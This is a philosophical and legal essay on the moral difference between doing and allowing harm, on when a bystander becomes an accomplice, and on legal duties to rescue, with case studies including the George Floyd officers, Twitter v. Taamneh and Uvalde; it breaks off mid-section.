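Thomson still believed that we have stronger duties not to interfere with people than to help them, but she knew of no thoroughly convincing account of why. Quinn offers one, using the case of a person trapped on a road whom someone could run over to save others. If we may run him over whenever the others stand to gain more than he stands to lose, his wishes never decide the matter, and running him over is wrong only when it would do too much harm overall. Quinn concludes that his body would then belong to the community, which could use it however was best overall. For his body to be his own, his say over what happens to it must sometimes outweigh other people's greater needs.

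The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Quinn's argument depends on people being able to waive this right. If it were just as wrong to harm someone who asked for it, the right wouldn't give him any special say. Rachels's patient with throat cancer asks his doctor to end his pain, so a lethal injection would respect his say over his own body. Rachels could therefore be wrong about killing in general and still be right that this patient's doctor may give the injection.

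Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn's argument would support many other distinctions equally well. We could give people a say over the upper halves of their bodies and let others use the lower halves whenever that did more good. This would be arbitrary, but everyone would still have a say over something. Quinn needs to explain why protection from harm should come first.

Fiona Woollard tries to explain the difference with the idea of imposition, which occurs when one person's needs or behaviour intrude on what belongs to someone else. If the attacker breaks a man's ribs, he imposes on the man's body directly. If morality required you to give up a kidney whenever a stranger needed it more, the stranger's need would also be an imposition on your body. Woollard argues that for our bodies and belongings to be truly ours, we need protection against both kinds of imposition. That protection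 requires forbidding others to harm us and allowing us not to prevent every harm to them.

Woollard's account is better than Quinn's because it explains why the prohibition on harming and the permission to allow harm go together. It also suggests why the permission has limits. On this account, the stranger has a reason to object to donating a kidney or risking his life for the victim, because a duty to do either would take away much of his control over his body. He has very little reason to object to pressing an alarm, since that duty would take away almost none.

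Liu offers a simpler explanation. Whether someone kills you or lets you die, you lose your life and your authority over it. But if he kills you, he also unjustly interferes with that authority, so killing involves one more evil and needs a greater good to justify it. A reviewer objected that a drowning man might also claim some authority over a bystander who could throw him a life preserver, and that refusing to throw it would interfere with that authority. The objection matters because Liu can't just assume that authority over oneself is more important than a claim on somebody else's help. But a man's authority over his own arm is obviously different from his claim to the use of yours.

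### Holding people to requirements

Samuel Scheffler thinks we can show that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters without saying exactly where it lies. When you hold yourself to a moral requirement, you see it as your task to regulate your own conduct, which is something you do, not something you allow to happen. So you already give special importance to what you do. Scheffler argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this. If morality only required us to bring about the best results available, we would have to see ourselves and others only as instruments for producing them. But when we blame a person for falling short of a requirement, we think he deserves it, whether or not blaming him does any good.

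The first half of this is plausible, but Stefan Fischer doubts the second. He sees no reason why people couldn't consistently accept a moral rule that treats what they do and what they allow as equally important. If Scheffler were right, people who reject the distinction would be mistaken about morality and also confused about what it is to be subject to it. That is hard to believe of Rachels, who doesn't seem confused when he blames Jones for letting his cousin drown.

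Fischer gives a psychological argument instead. A moral community can't stay stable unless most of its members care about morality, and he claims that people like us can care about it only if it treats doing harm as harder to justify than allowing it. Caring takes attention, emotion and self-control, which we also need for other parts of our lives. He describes a medical researcher who discovers, the day before production begins, that her new drug will cause severe harm. We would expect her to lose sleep and think about little else until she had prevented the harm. If we had to respond this way to every serious harm we could help prevent, we would have no time or energy for anything else.

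This is a good argument for demanding less of people who fail to prevent distant harms. It supports the distinction less clearly in emergencies, since someone who sees a beating and has an alarm within reach has to be alert for only a few seconds. And even if we can't live together without believing something, it may not be true.

### Doubts about how much it matters

Jonathan Bennett thought that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no importance in itself. On his account, when a person does harm, most of the other things they could have done would have avoided it, so avoiding it is usually easy. A person who allows harm usually has only a few ways to prevent it, and these may well be difficult or require sacrifice. Bennett agreed that being involved in a harm is worse when one could easily have avoided it, and he concluded that this is why killing is usually worse than letting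 die. He held that the two are equally bad when they are equally difficult to avoid and nothing else differs.

Difficulty certainly matters, but other things seem to matter too. Throwing someone a life preserver can be much easier than not killing a man who has treated you appallingly. Suppose you could save five people by driving over one, and stopping would take no more effort than driving on. If only difficulty and the number of deaths mattered, you should drive on, but most people think you must stop. Bennett could say they are mistaken, but then he would be rejecting their view of the case more than explaining it.

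Jeff McMahan doubts that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters as much as its defenders claim. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, he considers someone who must either kill one person or let two others die. If she refuses to kill, one more person will die. McMahan asks whether how she acts on a single occasion could matter more than everything good in that additional person's life.

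Quinn could answer that the woman refuses to kill because the person she would have to kill has a say over his own life, not because she wants to keep her own record clean. This is a good answer, but the two who will die have lives of their own too, and nobody asked for their consent. The doctrine is harder to accept the more people she could save. Its defenders can set a limit, and Liu's version is modest enough to leave open whether killing one person is harder to justify than letting five die. But a more modest doctrine gives less guidance on cases like the judge's.

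Mogensen and MacAskill, and separately Nye, also object that the doctrine would leave us unable to do anything. A trip to the shops may delay a driver, change whom he meets, and lead through a long chain of events to somebody's death centuries later. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, it seems we should stay as passive as we can. Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only if it increases someone's risk of harm, judged beforehand. Going shopping is as likely to prevent a distant death as to cause one, so it increases nobody's risk. The reply seems right, although it means the doctrine is partly about risk and not only about who brings about what.

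### Should it matter to the victim?

*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises perhaps the most troubling objection. Maria is driving to a hospital and will die if she doesn't get there soon. In one case, she passes Wilfred, who is lying injured by the road and will die unless she stops to help. In the other, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and Maria can reach the hospital only by driving over him. Most people would say that she may leave Wilfred by the road in the first case but may not drive over him in the second.

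Wilfred loses his life if Maria drives on, whether he is by the road or on the bridge. He would rather not die, but he may not care whether someone kills him or lets him die. It would certainly be odd for his friends to spend money to make sure that any avalanche that crushes him is one a bystander failed to stop rather than one a bystander started. If Wilfred has no reason to care about the difference, it is hard to see why Maria should have to die because of it.

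One reply is that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged. But we are trying to explain why killing him would wrong him when letting him die would not, so we can't use the wrong itself as the explanation.

Liu's idea of interference suggests a better reply. Suppose a neuroscientist points a device at you that is meant to control your mind, but it has no effect because he made a mistake. You have lost nothing, yet you have good reason to object. Wilfred likewise has reason to want to decide for himself whether to give up his life for Maria, and she takes that decision from him if she drives over him. If he told her to go ahead, the case would be quite different. This gives Wilfred something to care about besides his death, without assuming that killing is worse than letting die. But it is still surprising that having a say should matter so much when the choice is whether he or Maria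 will die.

The objection doesn't apply to practical reasons for the distinction. We might all be better off if people followed a rule that treats harming as worse than failing to help, because this would let us plan our lives, trust strangers and know what others expect of us. Wilfred and Maria both benefit from living under the rule, whatever happens to them on the road. But the rule should then excuse failures to help only where excusing them makes people better off. Travellers would lose almost nothing if everyone expected them to press an alarm within reach, and any of them might one day need that help.

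## When does a bystander share in another person's wrong?

Suppose instead that a loose advertising board is about to fall on the man on the platform and break his ribs. The stranger could bring help in time by pressing the alarm, but he doesn't. He knows as much as he did about the beating, helping would again take only a second, and the man suffers the same injury. It is hard to see why the stranger should deserve more blame for not pressing the alarm in one case than in the other.

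The attacker's free choice to carry out the beating doesn't make the stranger any less responsible, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide among themselves. The attacker still deserves as much blame as he would if no bystander had been on the platform.

The attacker's choice matters in another way. A stranger can't be an accomplice to a falling board, but when another person does the harm, that person commits a separate wrong in which the stranger may share. If he does, the victim can hold him to account for the beating as well as for failing to raise the alarm.

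### Jim and the captain

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, judge them by how much happiness or suffering results. In his half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), a book he wrote with J.J.C. Smart, Bernard Williams argued that consequentialism implies negative responsibility, the view that a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he brings about. If only results matter, the stranger's choice about the alarm depends only on what will happen if he presses it and what will happen if he doesn't. It makes no difference in itself whether another man's decision or a loose screw causes the harm.

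Williams illustrated this with a story. Jim, who is on a botanical expedition in South America, comes to a small town where soldiers have tied twenty villagers up against a wall. The captain chose the villagers at random and is about to have them shot to discourage protest. As a courtesy to a foreign guest, he offers to let Jim shoot one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim can't overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

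A utilitarian will say that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams doubts that the answer is obvious, though he doesn't insist that Jim should refuse. He thinks utilitarians reach it by leaving out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does. This idea has more force in his other example. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on them, and points out that if George turns it down, it will go to a man likely to pursue the work with more zeal. According to Williams, utilitarians must say that George should obviously take the job, which is much harder to believe.

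Williams agrees that if Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him "You could have prevented it". But he denies that Jim would have made the killings happen. Jim could have done that only by making Pedro shoot, and turning down an offer doesn't make anyone shoot. If the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, he would be lying. The soldiers have their own plans, and Jim's refusal only gives them the opportunity to carry them out.

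This is convincing about who would be doing the killing, but less helpful for deciding what Jim should do, since we can have a very strong reason to prevent something even if we wouldn't be making it happen. The case is also a poor test of whether killing is worse than letting die, because the villager Jim shoots would otherwise die a moment later, and the villagers want him to accept the offer.

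Utilitarians also reply that refusing would be squeamish and self-indulgent, because the terrible feelings Jim would have after shooting a man matter very little compared with nineteen lives. Williams answers that Jim's horror expresses his belief that shooting the man would be wrong, and that Jim doesn't regard it as an unpleasant experience to be weighed against the lives. He can't find out whether the belief is true by asking how unpleasant it is to have. This seems right, but Jim still has to ask whether the belief is true, and he may well conclude that it isn't.

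Williams's argument doesn't support excusing the stranger on the platform. He says Jim couldn't adequately respond by calling the matter none of his business. He also doesn't rely on the difference between action and inaction, which he thinks is important but too unclear to settle very difficult cases.

Samuel Scheffler's view falls between that of Williams's opponents and the view that we are responsible only for what we do. He regards the harms we do as primary manifestations of our agency, and the harms we fail to prevent, including those other people do, as secondary ones. He thinks we are less responsible for harms we fail to prevent, but that not having started a disastrous chain of events doesn't automatically excuse us for letting it continue.

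Scheffler's view fits most people's judgments about the platform. It leaves open how much less responsible we are for what we fail to prevent, although often the exact figure won't matter. In crude numbers, which Scheffler doesn't use, Jim should shoot if a death he fails to prevent counts for more than a twentieth of a death he causes. On almost any figure, the stranger should press the alarm, because he would lose only a second. But even if he is partly responsible for the broken ribs, it doesn't follow that he took part in the beating.

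### Making a difference through someone else

Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that perpetrators and accomplices both make a causal difference to the wrongs they are responsible for. An accomplice makes this difference by affecting what the perpetrator does.

Gardner explains this with verbs such as "kill". If a man goes away for a month and leaves his small child locked in the house without food, he kills her by omission. If he fails to stop someone else from poisoning her, he doesn't kill her, because he contributes to her death only through another person's killing her. Someone who pays a hitman causes the hitman to kill and thereby causes the death, but only the hitman is the killer. Similarly, nobody tortures, coerces or enslaves merely by contributing to another person's doing so, and the same seems true of beating a man on a platform.

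This clearly separates perpetrators from accomplices, but it doesn't separate accomplices from people who fail to prevent a wrong. Gardner thinks there is no general line between those two groups. He sympathizes with the view that everyone has reason to care about wrongdoing, whoever does it. If I promise to send someone a paper, only I can keep the promise, but other people may have as much reason as I do to see that I keep it, and they can remind me or help me. Similarly, only the attacker can refrain from beating the man, but everyone on the platform has reason to see that he refrains. A bystander who could stop the attacker but doesn't may thereby become an accomplice.

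If failing to prevent a wrong could make us complicit in it, we might all seem to be accomplices to nearly everything. Gardner replies that each of us is usually better placed to prevent our own wrongs than other people's. We often know little about what others are planning, we may be far away, and interfering can do more harm than good. We would waste a lot of effort if we watched everyone else as closely as we watch ourselves, so merely failing to prevent a wrong often isn't enough for complicity.

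This explains why someone on the other side of town isn't an accomplice to the beating. But the stranger is clearly well placed to prevent the wrong, since he can see exactly what is happening and is standing beside an alarm. So Gardner's view seems to imply that he is complicit in the beating, unless he had a justification.

I find this hard to accept. In the earlier case, the stranger is holding on to a toddler, so he has a justification, and on Gardner's view he may not be an accomplice. If the child's mother then takes the child's hand and he still does nothing, he is to blame, but it would be odd to say that he has joined in the attack. Gardner is asking whether the stranger should have stopped the beating, which is a different question from whether he had any part in it.

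### Help that wasn't needed

Gardner's account also has to deal with accomplices who seem to make no difference. One person lends tools to a burglar who would have got in without them, and another urges on a kidnapper who was going ahead anyway. Gardner follows English law in saying that these people are complicit only if the tools actually helped the burglar and the urging actually encouraged the kidnapper. Otherwise they merely tried to be accomplices, just as a man who shoots at someone and misses has tried to commit murder.

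On Gardner's view, someone who helped with the burglary must still justify helping, even if it would have happened anyway. He considers an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, someone else would. Gardner grants that there may be just as many arms deals in the world whatever this man does, but says the dealer can't simply subtract his competitors' deals from his own. The dealer must justify the deals he makes, and he can do that by pointing to other people's deals only if he made his own to prevent theirs, which he obviously didn't.

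The argument also applies to George. If he takes the laboratory job to keep a more zealous man out, he can at least offer that as a justification, but he can't if he takes it for the salary, even though the zealous man is still kept out. The stranger's friends might similarly say that somebody else would have stood there and done nothing if he hadn't. That would be a very bad excuse, because he wasn't standing there to keep a worse bystander away.

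### Taking part on purpose

Christopher Kutz instead argues that a person is complicit when he intends to play his own part in something that people do together, whether or not his part makes a difference. The lookout has this intention. He stands by the stairs because that is his job in the attack. The stranger stands near the alarm because he is waiting for a train, and even if he decides not to press it, he isn't doing so as his part in the attack.

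On this account, the stranger may deserve serious blame without being complicit. The French jurist André Tunc disagreed. He argued that a stone beside a murder bears no responsibility, whereas a man who could interfere but decides not to is participating in the murder. The comparison shows that we can expect more of a man than of a stone, but not that the man participates, since he may have decided only to keep out of it.

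Gardner thinks Kutz gives up the causal view too quickly. They seem to disagree about two kinds of people.

- The stranger on the platform makes a difference, because the beating would have stopped if he had pressed the alarm, but he has no intention of taking part. Gardner's account can count him as an accomplice, while Kutz's can't.
- Imagine a useless lookout who goes to the wrong staircase, on a night when no police come, for an attacker who has forgotten about him and never needed him. He intends to take part but contributes nothing. Kutz's account can count him as an accomplice, while Gardner's says that he only tried to be one.

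Useless lookouts are probably rare. If the attacker knew that a friend had promised to keep watch, the promise may have given him confidence, which would be a contribution. So the disagreement matters mainly for bystanders, and there Kutz's verdict is better. The victim can truthfully say "you helped him" to the lookout but not to the stranger, because the attacker got nothing from the stranger that he wouldn't have had if the stranger had stayed at home.

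Intention may still be too strict a test. Suppose a shopkeeper sells the attacker an iron bar, knowing what he wants it for. The shopkeeper only wants the money and doesn't care whether the beating takes place. He doesn't seem to be playing a part in it, yet most of us would say he helped. We could answer that a person shares in a wrong if he intends to take part in it or knowingly helps the perpetrator. This test includes the shopkeeper and leaves out the stranger, but it also includes many companies whose customers misuse what they sell.

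The guard is harder to classify. If he agreed with the attacker to look away, he is an accomplice on any view, because his silence is his part in the plan. If he is merely lazy, he has broken his role duty, which makes his omission worse than the stranger's but doesn't by itself turn it into help. But if the attacker chose this platform because everyone knows that this guard never does anything, the guard's laziness gave the attacker an advantage, though the guard may never have thought of it that way.

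### From the passer-by to the co-attacker

If a woman on the platform walks past with her headphones on and never notices the beating, she isn't to blame for anything.

A silent onlooker who could easily help is to blame for his own failure to do so, unless he has an excuse. If he walks away in disgust, he dissociates himself from the attack, but we can still blame him for doing nothing for the victim.

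Suppose a spectator stays to watch, and the attacker enjoys having an audience. Even if the spectator is silent, his presence affects what the attacker does. In *R v Coney* (1882), English prosecutors charged three men who had stood in the crowd at an illegal prize fight. Nobody proved that they had cheered or done anything else to help. The trial court told the jury, in effect, that going to watch was enough, and the jury convicted them of assault. A higher court quashed the convictions by eight votes to three. Most of the judges held that being there on purpose can be evidence of encouragement but isn't conclusive proof of it.

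The decision seems right, although the crowd matters a great deal in a prize fight, since few people would fight for money without spectators. Under English law, a bystander whose presence encourages an attacker is not an accomplice unless he intends to encourage the attacker, even if he realizes that the attacker is enjoying his attention. Coming by arrangement is good evidence of that intention, whereas a traveller who was only waiting for a train can more easily deny having it. Whether or not he is legally an accomplice, a traveller who sees that his staring spurs the attacker on has an extra moral reason to stop staring.

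The man who covers the alarm with his hand does more than the silent onlooker, because he stops someone else from helping. He enables the harm to continue, even if he has never spoken to the attacker and doesn't like him. The victim would have been better off if the man had stayed at home, which isn't true of the onlooker. If he covers the alarm because he wants the beating to go on, he shares in the wrong on Gardner's account and probably on Kutz's. If he leans against the alarm without noticing, he doesn't wrong anyone on purpose, and we should treat him much like the woman in headphones.

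The lookout has an understanding with the attacker. He helps make it safe to start a beating, rather than taking advantage of one already under way, so the victim's complaint against him includes the attacker's blows. A co-attacker, finally, lands blows himself. He is a perpetrator, and he would be responsible for a beating even if his companion had run away.

These steps are ordered by involvement, and blame needn't rise with each one. A lookout may deserve less blame than a silent onlooker who is enjoying himself if the attacker has threatened to kill the lookout's brother. The man with his hand on the alarm may also do more damage than the lookout if no police are near the station.

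### The officers who were with Derek Chauvin

On 25 May 2020, the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes. Two other officers, J. Alexander Kueng and Thomas Lane, helped hold Floyd down. A third, Tou Thao, kept the onlookers back, including an off-duty firefighter who wanted to give medical help. Minnesota prosecutors charged Kueng, Lane and Thao with aiding and abetting both murder and manslaughter, and later dropped the murder charges.

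| Officer | Minnesota conviction | Minnesota sentence | Federal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin | Second-degree and third-degree murder, second-degree manslaughter | 22½ years | 21 years |
| Thao | Aiding and abetting second-degree manslaughter | 4 years 9 months | 3½ years |
| Kueng | The same (guilty plea) | 3½ years | 3 years |
| Lane | The same (guilty plea) | 3 years | 2½ years |

Chauvin's state sentence was about 5 to 7.5 times as long as the others'. This difference doesn't show how much more severely a perpetrator is punished than an accomplice, because only he was convicted of murder and two of the others pleaded guilty.

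The three officers were convicted in Minnesota state court as accomplices to Chauvin's crime, and in federal court for their own omissions. The federal jury found that all three had violated Floyd's rights by failing to give him medical care, and that Thao and Kueng had also violated them by failing to stop Chauvin. Prosecutors didn't charge Lane with failing to stop Chauvin. Lane had twice asked whether they should turn Floyd on his side.

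All three officers did more than watch. Two had their hands on Floyd, and Thao stood between him and people who wanted to help, much like the man with his hand over the alarm. Their convictions as accomplices therefore don't show that an officer who only watched would be an accomplice, though his duty as an officer would make it easier to convict him for failing to act.

### Standing back and watching

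In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group. They also alleged that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS material to the users most likely to be interested in it.

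The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), unanimously rejected the claim. It read "aids and abets" as requiring conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another's wrong, and noted that such liability was never meant to cover passive bystanders. Courts consider both how much a defendant helped and how much he knew, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Nobody had alleged that the attacker planned the massacre on these platforms, or that ISIS got any special treatment. The Court thought the complaint rested mainly on "passive nonfeasance", a failure to act. The family had identified no duty to remove such users, and the Court added that even if there had been one, such distant inaction would not have counted as knowing and substantial help with this attack.

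If this is right, the companies resemble the stranger on the platform. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?* argues that the comparison fails. A social media platform would sooner or later stop working if the company behind it really did nothing. So a company that hosts a terrorist's videos is doing something for as long as it hosts them, and it also acts through its algorithm every time the algorithm recommends one.

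The same article points out an odd result of the Court's description. If continuing a service is an omission, then ending it must be an act. Suppose protesters use a platform to avoid the secret police. If the company shut them out, it would be actively helping the police, so it might have to keep serving the protesters to avoid liability.

The criticism seems right about what the companies did. Suppose the lookout installs a camera that texts the attacker whenever a policeman approaches the station, and then goes home. He has still kept watch for the attacker, and it would be silly to say that he merely failed to switch the camera off once it was running. But suppose instead that the camera is a public service that sends thousands of commuters the same texts about crowds and delays. The person who runs it is still doing something, but he has no particular connection with this beating, even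 if he knows some subscribers are criminals.

That is probably a better reason for the decision than passivity. Transnational Litigation Blog accepts that the result may be correct, because the companies apparently didn't know about the Reina attack and their general services had too little to do with it. But it objects to calling their conduct passive, because a victim who sues over an omission must first show that the defendant had a duty to act. If everything an automated system does counts as its owner's inaction, companies could escape liability for an act by automating it.

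### Later American rulings

The Court has kept to this approach. In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers, and that they had declined to impose controls that would have prevented those sales. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct didn't amount to aiding and abetting. It said that omissions rarely count unless the defendant had an independent duty to act, and that an ordinary merchant doesn't become liable just by knowing that some of her customers will misuse what she sells.

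The Court contrasted the manufacturers with the mail-order pharmacy in an older case, *Direct Sales*. A typical doctor bought about 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a *month*, offered him special discounts, pressed him to buy more, and carried on after officials warned it. Our shopkeeper with the iron bar would be in a similar position if he had also rung the attacker every week to ask whether he needed another. Even if the pharmacy cared only about money, it had plainly made the doctor's illegal business its own.

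A 2026 copyright case went further in requiring intention. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox, which had received more than 163,000 infringement notices over two years. According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed the verdict, and Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a claimant can show this only if the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knobbe Martens's *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* reports that Justice Sotomayor thought this test might be too narrow. She reasoned instead from the ordinary law of aiding and abetting but agreed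 that Cox wasn't liable.

Under the majority's rule, a shopkeeper who knowingly sells an ordinary iron bar to a violent man would escape liability for the beating, because he neither encouraged it nor made a bar that is useful only for beatings. That rule may be sensible for companies with millions of customers but still fail to describe well what the shopkeeper did.

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided in June 2026, members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had built a surveillance system for the Chinese government, designed to find them, and that officials used it to arrest and torture them. If the allegations were true, Cisco did far more than stand by. But the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to decide whether Cisco was complicit, because six justices held that courts have no power to create new claims of this kind under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that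 lets foreigners bring certain cases in American courts.

The Court also interpreted the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows claims against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. It held that the Act doesn't cover people who merely aid a torturer, because "subjects" implies a causal connection between torturer and victim, and an aider may be a step or more removed. This is close to Gardner's point that nobody becomes a torturer by contributing to someone else's torture. Gardner would add that such a person can still be an accomplice, which is consistent with the ruling because Congress had written the law to cover only torturers.

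## When does the law punish a failure to intervene?

Suppose a toddler is drowning in a shallow fountain, and a stranger watches because he doesn't want to get his shoes wet. Under the ordinary Anglo-American rule, he commits no crime. Kleinig explains that the law doesn't require even an easy rescue of a child unless the potential rescuer has a legally recognized relationship to that child. Vermont and Minnesota were exceptions when Kleinig wrote in 1986.

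The law first recognized duties to act in relationships such as a parent's with his dependent children. Courts then extended these duties to contracts, such as the one between a master and his apprentice, and later to some informal undertakings. *How Omissions Aren't Special* (Greasley, 2023) gives English cases for several of these duties, including the following three.

- A parent has to feed his child. The case is *R v Gibbins and Proctor* (1918).
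- Someone whose job is to close a railway gate has to close it. This was the duty in *R v Pittwood* (1902), the case of a level-crossing keeper.
- Someone who starts a fire has to put it out or call the fire brigade, as in *R v Miller* (1983).

The guard on the platform is in much the same position as the level-crossing keeper. His employer pays him to watch the cameras, but his duty is to protect the passengers, just as the keeper's duty is to protect road users who didn't hire him.

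Greasley points out that failing in a duty is a crime only if the failure is culpable enough to deserve criminal punishment. A guard who misses the start of a beating because he is sneezing has hardly failed in his duty, while one who watches the whole beating without intervening has failed about as badly as he could.

### Two overdoses

Two English heroin cases show how a duty that comes from creating a danger can make someone liable for a death. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to someone who injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not killed him, because the victim had injected himself voluntarily. In *R v Evans* (2009), a woman supplied drugs to her sister, watched her die of an overdose during the night, and didn't call an ambulance until it was too late. The court held that she was guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence,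 because she had created the danger and so had a duty to help.

The sister's case differs from that of the woman with the poisoned teapot, whose earlier act is enough to make her a killer if the man drinks. Supplying the drugs was not enough to make the sister a killer, by the reasoning in *Kennedy*. She was guilty because she supplied them and then failed to get help, so her omission was an essential part of the crime.

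### The same crime or a smaller one

The law can punish an omission in two ways. If the person had a role duty, a court can convict him of the same crime as someone who acted. The sister in *Evans* was guilty of manslaughter, and the supplier in *Kennedy* might have been too if he had given the injection. A statute can also require strangers to help and make failing to do so a separate, lesser offence. According to Kleinig, most European legal systems require bystanders to give easy aid to someone in grave danger if they recognize the opportunity and are able to help.

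Under the first method, the law holds the sister responsible for a death, while under the second it holds the stranger responsible only for not helping.

A separate offence also avoids some problems of proving causation. To convict the guard of causing the injury, prosecutors would have to show that the victim would have been better off if the guard had raised the alarm. A law against not helping could apply whether or not harm followed, as in Douglas Husak's comparison with stop signs.

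### Why treat omissions differently?

Andrew Simester gives the best-known recent defence of the ordinary rule in *Fundamentals of Criminal Law* (2021). As Greasley presents it, he starts from the fact that there is no limit to what each of us fails to prevent. We could all send more money to charity, and an average legal academic could perhaps have been an excellent nurse. The law can't hold people responsible for all of this, so there must be some special connection between a person and a harm before he has to account for not preventing it.

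Simester's main argument is that requiring people to act restricts their liberty more than forbidding them to act. A law against drowning the other swimmers at a beach leaves you free to do almost anything else, but a law requiring you to save them leaves you free to do nothing else until you have finished. He also argues that omissions are usually less culpable than the corresponding acts. And he thinks we would lose our sense of what a litterer does if we treated everyone who failed to pick up the litter as though they had dropped it.

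Greasley agrees about the litter, but she denies that omissions are special. The law doesn't hold us responsible for everything that depends on our *acts* either. The death in *Kennedy* would not have happened without the supplier, yet the court held that he had not killed anyone. So for both acts and omissions, the law needs principles to pick out which of the events that depend on us are our responsibility. It uses rules about causation for acts and duties for omissions.

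This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the law punishes harmful acts and ignores harmful omissions, but the law still treats the two differently. Everyone has a legal duty not to punch the man on the platform, while only a few people have a legal duty to help him. Greasley's definition of an omission, which is close to Kleinig's, covers failing to do what any decent person in the same position would have done. By that definition, the man at the fountain plainly omits to save the toddler, yet the ordinary rule doesn't punish him. Her argument therefore seems more successful as a case for changing the law than as a description of it.

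### Are omissions less culpable?

Simester's claim about culpability faces a puzzle that both of them recognize. A parent who deliberately starves his child seems as bad as one who poisons her. But a stranger who drowns a child seems worse than one who lets a child drown, even if both want the child to die. Like Rachels's pair and Hill's, the two comparisons support opposite conclusions.

Greasley suspects that the two strangers don't have quite the same intention. One intends to do the killing himself, while the other intends to do nothing and let the death happen. She leaves open whether this makes the comparison unfair or is the moral difference we were looking for.

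She also notices that the parent who starves his child is bringing up a child, and doing it appallingly, rather than simply doing nothing. The same is true of an anaesthetist who fails to notice that a patient's oxygen pipe has come loose, and of Simester's factory technician, who may forget to turn a safety switch on or turn it off by mistake. It hardly matters which the technician does. Omissions seem most like acts when they are ways of doing something badly. This describes the guard well, and explains why his inaction looks different from the stranger's even though both merely watch.

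Simester thinks acts and omissions are so rarely alike in other respects that omissions will nearly always be less culpable in practice, and that this gives the law a reason to leave them unpunished by default. Greasley answers that if we can find hardly any matching pairs, we have too few comparisons to say what is typical. Besides, even if every omission were slightly less culpable than the matching act, many omissions would still be bad enough to punish. Letting your children starve is far worse than a minor assault, which is a crime. The second reply is stronger, because a wrong can deserve punishment even when another is worse, as theft does even though robbery is worse.

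### How much liberty would a duty to rescue cost?

A duty to act doesn't always restrict people more than a prohibition does. Greasley compares being required to share your sunscreen on a beach with being banned from the beach. She grants that a duty to act rules out everything else while it lasts, but sometimes it lasts only a few seconds. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that she was dying and that the actor Henry Fonda could save her by crossing the room and touching her forehead. His freedom to stay where he is counts for hardly anything against her life.

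The guard has even less reason to complain that the law restricts his liberty. He chose a job watching cameras, and the law only forbids him to ignore them while he is on duty. Greasley says the same of air traffic controllers, who can't accept the post and then decline to warn pilots who are about to collide.

A duty to perform easy rescues could demand too much if it applied again and again, and Greasley admits that it is hard to say how many the law could require of one person. But a man who has to press an alarm once in ten years isn't close to the limit.

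### Could the law be fair to strangers?

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term "Bad Samaritan" for the sort of person a rescue law would punish. A Bad Samaritan is a stranger to the victim who fails to warn, rescue or call for help, though he could have done so without unreasonable burden or risk to anyone. The victim suffers harm or worse harm as a result, and the Bad Samaritan is to blame for all this. Greasley reports that her students almost always argue against punishing him. They say that he may not have realized what was happening, that the law would force people to be heroes, and that there might be too many Bad Samaritans to punish.

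She replies that most of these objections disappear if the law applies only when the bystander can plainly see what will happen unless he helps, and that he can help without unreasonable risk or burden. Nobody could then accuse the law of demanding heroism, since it would require only the moral minimum.

That makes the law fairer, but it makes prosecutions harder. A prosecutor would have to prove what was obvious to the stranger, who can say he thought the attacker and victim were two friends fooling around. Courts decide what people knew in many other cases, so this difficulty doesn't rule out such a law, but it is a reason to expect few convictions. The law may also be too vague. People ought to be able to tell in advance what it requires, and a poor swimmer can't tell from "reasonable cost" how far into a lake he has to go. A law that required only a call for help would be much clearer,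 and it would be enough for the man on the platform.

Greasley's answer about crowds is less convincing. She agrees with Simester that the law can't condemn everyone on a packed beach who failed to help a swimmer, and says that when there are too many potential rescuers, each may no longer have a duty to help. But this seems to excuse all five onlookers on the platform, even if each can see that nobody is getting help.

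Simester says his analysis does not rule out a legal duty of easy rescue. He thinks a bystander starts with a right not to get involved, which the victim's need can override. Greasley thinks being the only person who can easily help already connects someone to the harm, as a job or a family tie does. They could therefore support the same law while disagreeing about why it is justified.

### The school gunman in Uvalde

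Police officers have a role duty, but it is still difficult to convict them for failing to act. On 24 May 2022, an 18-year-old gunman killed nineteen students and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Nearly 400 officers responded. According to KSAT's *TIMELINE* (2026), a team led by U.S. Border Patrol agents shot the gunman dead 77 minutes after officers entered the school. Prosecutors charged two of the officers, Adrian Gonzales and his chief, Pete Arredondo, who both worked for the school district.

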